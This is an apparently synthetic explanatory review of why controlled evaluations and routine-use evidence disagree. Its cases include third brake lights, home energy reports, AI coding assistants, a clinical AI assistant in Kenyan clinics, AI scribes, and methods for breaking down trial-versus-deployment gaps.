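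Part of the decline in the table comes from changes in method rather than from drivers getting used to the lamp. *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane, 1987) bases its 15% reduction on a single summer, with an interval at least as wide as 7% to 22%. When Kahane and Hertz re-examined 1986 with about 25 times as many crash records, they found a reduction of only 5.1%.

The 11.3% figure was too high for a different reason. The fleet tests could count crashes per million miles, but police records don't include mileage. NHTSA's analysts therefore used crashes that the lamp shouldn't affect, such as head-on collisions, to indicate how much each group of cars was on the road:

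reduction = 1 − (rear impacts with lamp ÷ rear impacts without) ÷ (other crashes with lamp ÷ other crashes without)

In Florida in 1987, cars from the 1986 model year had 7,161 rear impacts and 25,989 other crashes. Cars from the 1985 model year, most of which lacked the lamp, had 6,773 and 22,959. The formula gives a reduction of 7%.

This method is sensitive to the age of the cars. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of crashes as cars get older, perhaps because older cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers. If we compare the 1986 cars with 1980 models instead of 1985 ones, the lamp appears to increase rear impacts by 20%. Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*, corrected for age by assuming that the share falls at a constant rate. The share barely changes in the first few years, so the correction was too large for new cars and exaggerated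 the lamp's benefit. With a better correction, Kahane and Hertz say, the earlier study would have come close to their own 8.5%. They also tested their method on pairs of model years that both had the lamp or both lacked it, and found an average false effect of only about 0.2%.

### How much was novelty?

Kahane and Hertz used one method throughout and still found that the effect halved between 1987 and 1989–95. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 7.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fading novelty is a much better explanation. About a quarter of American cars had the lamp in 1987 and most had it by 1995, so drivers saw it far more often and may have paid it less attention.

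The kinds of crashes prevented also changed in a way that fits this explanation. In 1987 the lamp reduced rear impacts by 14.6% in crashes involving three or more vehicles and by 9.8% in two-vehicle crashes, perhaps because drivers were reacting to a lamp two cars ahead. In 1989–95 the reduction was smaller in crashes involving three or more vehicles (2.5%) than in two-vehicle crashes (5.5%). Kahane and Hertz suggest that drivers can ignore a distant lamp more easily than one directly in front of them, although taller vehicles and tinted windows may also have blocked the view.

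The lamp was rarest on the road in 1986, so its effect should have been greatest that year, but the estimate was lower than in 1987. Kahane and Hertz call the difference significant. However, with the wider standard errors they use for their published intervals, the interval for the 3.5-point difference is about 0 to 7, so the difference may be due to chance.

Novelty is a poor explanation for the much larger drop in the lamp's effect between the fleet tests and the first years of general use. The lamp may well have been more noticeable during the tests, when few drivers had seen one. But the upper limit for 1986 is only 7.7%, so most of a 35% effect would have had to wear off while the great majority of cars still lacked the lamp. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, even though the fleet tests were small, with roughly 100 rear impacts to cars with the lamp. If the control cars covered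 the same distance, a 35% reduction would have an interval from about 17% to 49%, which is entirely above the 1986 upper limit.

Fleet drivers reported every impact, even those that caused no damage, whereas police-reported crashes usually involve at least several hundred dollars' worth of damage. The first evaluation warned that the two kinds of data might therefore not be comparable. If a slightly quicker reaction mostly prevents light bumps, the fleet tests would show a larger effect than the police data.

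But Kahane and Hertz found little sign that the lamp works better in minor crashes. In 1989–95 it reduced crashes with injuries by 4.0% and those with only property damage by 4.3%. It would be odd for an effect this steady to become several times larger just below the threshold for a police report, though nobody has the data to check. City driving doesn't explain the gap, because the lamp is less effective near traffic signals (a reduction of 1.8%, against 6.1% elsewhere), which should have made the taxi results smaller. Novelty probably explains the halving after 1987, but most of the gap between the fleet tests and ordinary roads remains unexplained.

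The remaining effect seems durable. It showed no significant decline from 1989 to 1995, although the data are compatible with a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point per year. Light trucks got the lamp in the early 1990s, when drivers were already used to seeing it on cars, and rear impacts to these trucks fell by 5.0% (0.3% to 9.4%).

### A small effect at a low price

The lamp was still justified, even though its effect was one-eighth the size of the original estimate. Kahane and Hertz put its cost at $13.60 per vehicle in 1994 dollars, including extra fuel and replacement bulbs, or about $206 million a year. They estimated that once every car and light truck had one, it would prevent 194,000 to 239,000 crashes and 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year, and save $655 million in property damage. On those figures, savings in property damage alone would cover the lamp's cost if it prevented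 only 1.4% of rear impacts, less than half the lower limit of the long-term estimate. NHTSA (1998) therefore announced the results as a success.

The lamp had no detectable effect on fatal crashes. The estimated reduction was 0.3%, with an interval from a 5.7% rise to a 6.2% fall. In about half of fatal rear impacts, the striking vehicle was travelling at 55 miles per hour or more, and braking a tenth of a second sooner would seldom save a life at that speed.

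NHTSA's 1983 forecast of the savings was about right, although its forecast of the effect was far too high. The agency predicted that the lights would prevent $434 million in damage a year. If that figure is in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimate published with it, it equals about $670 million in 1994 dollars, close to the later total of $655 million. The agency had made cautious assumptions about the cost of each crash and had counted no benefit on rural roads, and these errors offset its overestimate of the effect. The two totals are not strictly comparable because the later one includes light trucks.

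### Letters about the neighbours

A home energy report is a two-page letter to a household from its electricity company. It contains a bar chart comparing the household's use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and a list of ways to save. Opower, the company behind the reports, ran almost all its programmes as randomised trials, because a utility can easily leave a random group of customers off a mailing list. The trials therefore continued as the reports spread into routine use.

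Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households served by 58 utilities. He used the first ten sites, with 508,295 households, to predict the average saving at the next 101. A site is one group of customers in one trial, so a utility can have several.

At the first ten sites, the reports reduced electricity use by 1.7% over the first year. Allcott then used two methods to predict savings at the later sites, adjusting for differences between the early and later households, such as heating type and home size, and for how often the reports arrived. One used a regression to estimate how savings varied with these characteristics and predicted about 1.92%. The other gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones and predicted about 1.67%. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions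 were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points. If the reports went to all households served by large American utilities, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Household data made the regression's prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites, compared with 12% at the early ones. The regression therefore predicted larger savings at the later sites, but actual savings were smaller. Across individual sites, Allcott found no correlation between predicted and actual savings.

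Random variation between sites is unlikely to explain the difference. Savings ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. By a rough calculation based on that standard deviation, average savings at ten randomly chosen sites would differ from those at the other 101 by at least 0.41 points less than 1% of the time.

### Which utilities joined first

Opower's founders began with people they knew, then called other utilities they thought might be interested. They approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to join early, and those customers also responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until the early trials had succeeded and states had tightened their conservation requirements. Their customers saved less, which Allcott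 suggests may be because they are less engaged with their utility.

Utilities also chose which of their customers got the letters first. Many started with heavy users, who have more electricity to save and whose charts show them using more than their neighbours. When a utility expanded to a new group, that group saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the previous one, and much of that decline disappeared once Allcott accounted for how much electricity each group used.

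This pattern could arise without any manipulation. It is sensible to start with the customers likely to save most, and Allcott reports that neither Opower nor the utilities had much idea at first of where the letters would work best. But as a result, the trials measured the letters' effect on heavy users at willing utilities, while policymakers wanted to know the effect on everyone else.

### What randomisation rules out

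Confounding can't explain the gap between the early and later sites, because utilities chose recipients at random at both. Novelty can't explain it either, since Allcott measured savings over each site's first year, when the letters were equally new to everyone. Both sets of trials gave sound estimates for their own households, and the mistake was to assume that other households would respond like those in the early trials.

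The choice of sites is the best explanation for the decline, but Allcott could trace only part of it to recorded differences between utilities. After he accounted for expansion within each utility, savings were still 0.175 percentage points lower at sites that started a year later. Controlling for characteristics such as ownership and customers' environmental attitudes reduced this gap by just under a third, to 0.122 points. Unrecorded differences between utilities may account for the rest, though some of it could also reflect changes over time, such as households having already switched to more efficient appliances.

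Despite the overprediction, a utility would have predicted its own savings more accurately from randomised trials at other utilities than from a non-randomised study of its own customers. Allcott tried two non-randomised estimates at the first ten sites. One compared electricity use before and after the letters began, adjusting for the weather, and the other also adjusted for trends at untreated utilities in the same state. Both were far from the randomised result.

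Choosing the sites at random would have helped much more. Allcott simulated this by drawing random samples from the 111 sites and comparing their averages with the average for all 111. Even a fairly small random sample gave a better prediction than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. Sites taken in that order had an error close to that of random selection only once all but the last 10 to 30 were included.

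## Language-model assistants at work and in medicine

Language models, which produce text or code on request, improve so quickly that most published trials tested versions that are now out of date, whereas brake lights and energy letters barely changed while researchers studied them. The trials' results also conflict. In one, programmers with an AI assistant needed less than half the usual time for a set task, but in another, experienced developers took 19% longer with one on their own projects. Newer data suggest that assistants do speed up coding, though employers gain less than one would expect from the extra code. In medicine, clinicians in a large trial wrote better notes with an assistant, but their patients did not clearly do better.

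### Set tasks and real projects

The best-known early figure comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), 95 programmers took part, and Copilot made no significant difference to how many finished. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, gives the confidence interval for the time saved as 21% to 89%, so the true saving could be well below or above 55.8%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a later trial inside a company, in which developers were about 21% faster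 with AI.

Cui and colleagues studied Copilot in ordinary work rather than set tasks. They assigned it to some developers at Microsoft and Accenture and counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Lobentanzer reports that developers with Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. The researchers warned that the estimates were imprecise, partly because many developers did not comply with their assignment. Counting pull requests also does not measure their size or quality.

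*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well and had worked on for a long time, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time they spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code.

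Peng's result and METR's probably differ because the trials tested different tasks and different people. Peng's participants wrote a small server from scratch, so they didn't have to fit it into a large body of existing code, and the less experienced programmers gained most. METR chose experienced developers working on familiar projects, where an assistant can help least. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Neither does the age of the models, since METR's developers had the newer ones and did worse.

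Neither group judged its own speed well. Peng's programmers estimated that Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, less than the measured gain, while METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Developers who would not give up AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

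| Developers | When | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant, but both differ from the first by more than chance readily explains. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it was 0.69 times its value in the first trial for the returning developers (0.50 to 0.95) and 0.81 times for the new recruits (0.66 to 0.98). The figure for returning developers is rough because ten people were in both samples, but it is still hard to reconcile with *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review that describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged.

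By late 2025, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

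Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of eight tasks and seven hours on each of the other two, or 22% of the total time. But if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR (2026) therefore believes that its figures understate the true speed-up and calls them "only very weak evidence" of its size. That seems right. Some developers also ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) at once and did other work while they waited, so even the recorded hours are doubtful.

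### Estimates that need no AI-free group

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same AI-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the design measures the gain from using a better model, not the gain from using AI at all, and like Peng's study it covers only a single set task.

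Other estimates don't come from experiments. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These figures probably exaggerate the gain in people's work as a whole, because they cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent and because the time without AI is a model's guess.

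METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of that year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard they would otherwise have skipped.

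Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

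METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys to make the most ambitious estimate, which covers an entire company. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

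METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a judgement, because there is no comparable Anthropic without AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI now helps some highly skilled people a great deal, and the slowdown METR found in 2025 is a poor guide to the effects of current tools.

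### More code than finished software

Data from routine use cover far more programmers than the trials do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through their code repositories, task trackers and calendars. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet done so. After firms adopted simpler assistants that suggest code, developers committed 9% more code changes, but lines of code and pull requests did not rise significantly. After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests.

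Finished work did not increase as much as code output. Firms with agents completed slightly more tasks and projects, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Low take-up within firms can't explain the gap, because it would also shrink the gain in code. Chen and Stratton checked whether firms were completing fewer but larger tasks, and found no sign of it. Adoption did not measurably change employment either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce.

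The main obstacle was code review. Once firms had agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. For example, a team might write ten changes a week and have time to review all ten. If it writes 13 with an agent but reviewers still have time for only ten, the team still releases ten and the other three wait for review. If each review also takes 10% longer, the team releases about nine, fewer than before it had the agent, even though every programmer writes code faster.

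*Vibe Coding* cites a similar pattern among 22,000 developers tracked by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These figures don't show that AI caused the bugs, but they fit Chen and Stratton's better-controlled results.

Even without a queue for review, more code need not mean proportionately more progress, because coding is only part of the job. In July 2026, METR (2026) modelled what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would mean for its researchers:

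U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the researchers' overall productivity gain, and M is the factor by which code output rises, which is 8. The speed-up in coding itself is g, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work. If coding took half of researchers' time, an illustrative value, then eight times as much code would make them about 2.7 times as productive when σ is 0.5 and about 2.9 times as productive when σ is 2. Both figures assume the extra code is as useful as the old.

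None of this contradicts the trials. Chen and Stratton found gains in code output consistent with earlier estimates, though at the lower end, as expected when not everyone in a firm uses the tool. The assumption that a 30% gain in code would produce 30% more software was a forecast rather than a trial finding, and it was wrong.

### A model alone and a person using it

A language model's correct answer does not always lead its user to a correct decision. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, describe a trial by Bean and colleagues that used medical cases written by physicians. When language models received a complete case in one message, they identified the condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action, such as self-care or going to hospital, 56% of the time. When people discussed the cases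 with a model and then gave their own answers, they identified the condition in 34% of cases and the right action in 44%, which was no better than people without a model.

In this case, a randomised trial contradicted a benchmark. Nobody had deployed anything, so this is not an example of deployment data overturning a trial. The benchmark correctly measured how well a model answers a complete question, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a measure of how much the model helps people.

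Raman and colleagues reanalysed the data to see where the correct answers went missing:

| Who describes the case, and who answers | Condition identified |
|---|---|
| Physicians describe it in full; the model answers | 95% |
| Ordinary users describe it in one message; the model answers | 83% |
| Users and the model have a conversation; the model answers | 64% |
| Users and the model have a conversation; the user answers | 34% |

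About half of the loss, 31 percentage points, occurred before anyone had to act on the model's advice. People left out information or described it badly, and the models did worse in a conversation than with a single message. The other 30 points came from the difference between what the model could identify and what the person concluded. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this split is approximate, and another study might find a different one.

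A better model could recover much of the first half by asking for missing details and keeping track of the answers, and it might recover some of the second by stating its conclusion more clearly. But as long as the user decides, their decisions can still be far less accurate than the model's answers.

Professionals can lose the benefit of a language model's advice too. Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues with health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The model's advice led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and reviewers preferred the notes the workers wrote with its help. But the workers got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

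### Two studies in the same Kenyan clinics

The most informative medical evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, checks what clinicians type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions, so Penda made the checks automatic.

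*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the new version with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

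The published figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the assistant, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda telephoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those in the group without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most errors evidently did not stop people from recovering, so preventing some of them could hardly have a large effect on recovery. The raters also judged care from the written record, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce apparent errors without changing the care patients receive.

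Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial of 103 clinicians in the same network. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a possible benefit rather than slight harm. Adjustment was reasonable because the balance between the groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. But because the estimate changed direction after adjustment, it is not strong evidence of a benefit.

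The null result is also not strong evidence against a benefit, because the trial excludes only large effects. A 16% reduction in treatment failure, the same as the reduction in diagnostic errors in the first study, is well inside the interval. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

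Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool helped a clinical officer, Njeri, notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial that measures the failure rate after two weeks could miss this kind of benefit, because cases that matter a great deal to a few families could barely change that rate.

The trial did confirm the improvement in clinicians' notes. Experts were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when clinicians had the assistant (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). The assistant did not measurably improve how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. It reduced spending on antibiotics by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

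Clinicians still disregarded much of the advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, which means a more accurate model could do little to improve them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified.

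### Minutes saved on medical notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, allow a more direct comparison between trials and routine use. Lobentanzer reports that Microsoft advertised that its product, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per consultation. In a trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX reduced the time spent on notes by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. A competing product, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5%, with an interval from 1.8% to 17.2%.

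In a matched cohort study of DAX, documentation time fell more, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. That is a drop of about 15%, which is outside the trial's interval. However, doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If DAX saved 15% in those visits and nothing in the others, the average saving would be about 5%, which is within the trial's interval. The software may therefore have had the same effect in both studies when doctors used it. Doctors in the cohort study spent more time on records after hours, though, so some of the apparent saving may have been work they postponed.

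Both results are far below five minutes, though the advertised figure may have covered more than writing notes. In another study, of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought that a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved any.

### What newer models may change

Results that depend on a model's ability go out of date quickly. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI updated in 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and give more useful advice. Evidence on how people use advice should stay relevant longer. Developers and doctors misjudged how much time AI saved them, Nairobi clinicians passed over good alerts, and reviewers became the bottleneck when colleagues wrote more code. Better models could reduce these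 problems, particularly if their work needs less checking, but greater accuracy alone won't remove them.

Evidence on the newest models mostly concerns what they produce by themselves. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. These results don't show how much an employee could do with a model's help.

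Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare answers to real questions from doctors, without telling them which system had written each answer. The physicians preferred a specialised medical tool, OpenEvidence, to general models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which may have favoured it, although it also won on questions from another source. In any case, Bean's participants already had better answers to start from, and nobody in this study used the answers to treat a patient.

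Hospitals that use these systems every day could in principle supply the missing evidence, but their records may contain little of it. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), Unell, Fuentes and colleagues collected 74,729 interactions with a language model built into one medical centre's patient records. Users had rated only 1,196 of them (1.6%). The ratings do not represent all users, because trainee doctors used the system often but seldom rated its answers, while nurses did so much more readily. The ratings also record whether someone liked an answer, not whether it was correct or what happened to the patient.

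## Why the two kinds of study disagree

Neither kind of study was consistently better in these cases. Studies of routine use were right about the older mammography software, and randomised trials were probably right about kidney alerts. In others, both results were sound but answered different questions.

| Case | Controlled evaluation | Routine use | Pattern | Best-supported cause of the gap | More trustworthy |
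|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older mammography software | More cancers found in test sets and small studies | No clear gain | Positive test, then null deployment | Different comparisons; too many false marks | Routine use, for single readers |
| Current mammography AI | 29% more cancers found | 18% more | None | Chance is enough | The trial |
| Polyp detection | Detection up 21% | Up 11% to 13% | Positive trials, then weaker deployment | Chance is enough; weakened control groups possible | The trials, on whether it can work |
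| Epic's first sepsis model | Vendor's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan | Accuracy fell at a new site | Different definition and timing of sepsis | Michigan |
| Sepsis alerts and deaths | About 15% fewer deaths, with doubts | 31% fewer | Positive deployment, then unclear trials | Confounding and changes in recording, though chance is enough | The trials, cautiously |
| Kidney alerts | No effect on deaths | Fewer deaths | Positive deployment, then null trial | More complete recording of mild cases | The trials |
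| Bail risk scores | Simulated crime down by up to about a quarter | Little change in crime or jail | Failed forecast | Overrides; bail rarely changes behaviour | Field studies, for advisory scores |
| Third brake light | About 35% fewer rear impacts | 4.3% fewer | Positive test, then weaker deployment | Mostly unknown; some fading novelty | Crash records |
| Home energy reports | At least 1.67% savings predicted from early sites | 1.26% at later sites | Failed forecast | Unrepresentative early sites | Both, for their own households |
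| Coding assistants | 56% less time on a set task | More code, no clear rise in finished work | Failed forecast | Different outcomes; slow code review | Firm data, for finished work |
| Kenyan clinic assistant | Better notes, no clear effect on recovery | Fewer errors in notes | Looks like positive deployment, then null trial | Different outcomes | The trial |

### Five parts of a gap

A gap between a trial estimate and a deployment estimate has up to five parts: chance, different people and sites, different use of the aid, different outcomes or comparisons, and bias in either study. For risk ratios (RR), the parts add up on the logarithmic scale:

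ln(RR in trial) − ln(RR in routine use) = chance + people and sites + use + outcomes or comparisons + bias

Researchers can seldom estimate every term. For the third brake light, the risk ratio was about 0.65 in the fleet tests and 0.957 in the long term, a gap of −0.39 on the log scale. The loss of effect after 1987, which fading novelty probably explains, accounts for −0.04 of that, or about 12%. The rest had appeared by 1987, and no one has the data to divide it further. The parts can also interact. If people ignore an aid mainly at certain hospitals, the loss is due to both site and use, and any split between them is a matter of judgement.

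Drug research offers the best evidence that differences in design can explain most of a gap. *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 randomised trials, each paired with a study of insurance records that tried to copy it. The differences within pairs were 1.9 times as spread out as chance would produce, but accounting for three features of the trials reduced that figure to 1.003. Some trials began treatment in hospital, where insurance claims didn't record it. Some required patients to stop an existing drug when they joined, which changed the comparison. Others tested drugs that worked slowly, and patients in ordinary care often stop treatment early.

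That fit is probably too good, because the team chose the three features from ten candidates with only 29 pairs to test them on. A larger review of 106 pairs supports the general point (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*). Where the designs matched closely, 54 of 62 pairs (87%) agreed within the range expected from chance, compared with 30 of the other 44 (68%). If chance were the only source of disagreement, about 95% would have agreed, so some disagreement remains unexplained even among close matches. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs. Decision aids depend more on the people using them, so their unexplained disagreement may well be larger.

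### Chance

A study with many patients can look more precise than it is when it covers only a few sites. In Fenton's study, specificity fell by 3.0 percentage points at the seven facilities that introduced the older mammography software. NEJM Clinician describes a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which used the software. In that analysis, specificity fell by only 0.5 points, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Both falls were statistically significant, but one or two unusual facilities can easily distort an average of seven.

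Chance alone could also explain the gap between the trial and the deployment study of current mammography AI, and the gap between pooled trials and other studies of sepsis alerts. But it may not be the right explanation. The non-randomised sepsis studies have weaknesses that would exaggerate the benefit even if the studies were ten times as large.

### People and sites

Randomised trials can differ from each other more than they differ from routine use. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a collection of research abstracts, includes a trial of polyp-detection software in 1,373 people. Endoscopists found adenomas in 54.7% of people examined with the software and 53.9% of those examined without it, a risk ratio of about 1.01 (0.92 to 1.12). The pooled risk ratio from the 44 earlier trials is 1.19 times as high (1.07 to 1.33), a difference that chance does not readily explain. By comparison, the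 risk ratio in trials was only 1.09 times that in routine use. A clinic that sees no gain may therefore resemble this trial's hospitals, where detection was already high.

*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports another randomised trial, at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, with detection rates of 38.4% and 37.7%. It included only 497 patients, too few to rule out the average gain. By contrast, in the rural study described in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, detection rose for all three endoscopists, who were less specialised (a family doctor and two general surgeons). But the rises ranged from 2 to 9 percentage points, and the study only compared detection before and after the system was introduced.

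The home energy reports are the clearest case of a gap caused by the choice of sites, because random assignment at every site rules out most other explanations. Studies of coding assistants have the same problem with the choice of participants, since neither GitHub's participants nor METR's represent programmers in general.

The idea that trials get better results because their users are keener is more doubtful than it seems. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) surveyed the 24 endoscopists from the Stanford study, and 22 replied. Looking back, 86% said they had been enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy before trying the software. After using it, 81% trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies. Lack of enthusiasm therefore doesn't explain the null result.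 Many endoscopists in the randomised trials had a different kind of stake, because they also co-wrote the papers.

The two kinds of study can also disagree because people and equipment change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change. In the London breast-screening services, for example, a threshold set on old mammograms recalled far too many women. Studies from different periods can therefore disagree without either being biased, if each was right for its own period. In a before-after study, however, such changes can cause bias, because the analyst may credit their effects to the aid.

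### How people use the aid

An alert can improve an outcome only through a chain of events:

people helped = people flagged × share of flags that change a decision × share of changed decisions that improve the outcome

If a tool flags 100 people, doctors change their decisions for 50 of them, and one in ten of those changes prevents a death, the tool saves five lives. If doctors change their decisions for only 25 people in routine use, it saves two or three, even though its accuracy is the same. Bail scores lost much of their expected effect because judges overrode them, and some of the rest because bail seldom changed what defendants did. AI scribes were used less in the trial than in the cohort study, which may explain most of the gap between the two results.

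False alarms give people a reason to ignore an aid. Rex's *Another real world U.S. trial of computer aided detection fails to impress* describes a second large American centre where polyp-detection software disappointed. There, 82% complained of too many false positives and 58% found the software distracting. At Stanford, 43% found the unnecessary boxes bothersome and 57% turned off the sound. This annoyance makes it more plausible that doctors dismissed correct prompts, but doesn't prove it.

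Who receives an alert may matter as much as its accuracy. Taj and colleagues describe a programme at 19 American hospitals in which remote nurses reviewed risk scores every hour. Patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold had a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days (10% to 22%) than those at hospitals that did not yet have the programme. The study was not randomised and did not compare remote nurses with any other recipient, so it suggests but does not establish that fewer alerts are ignored when there is a dedicated reviewer.

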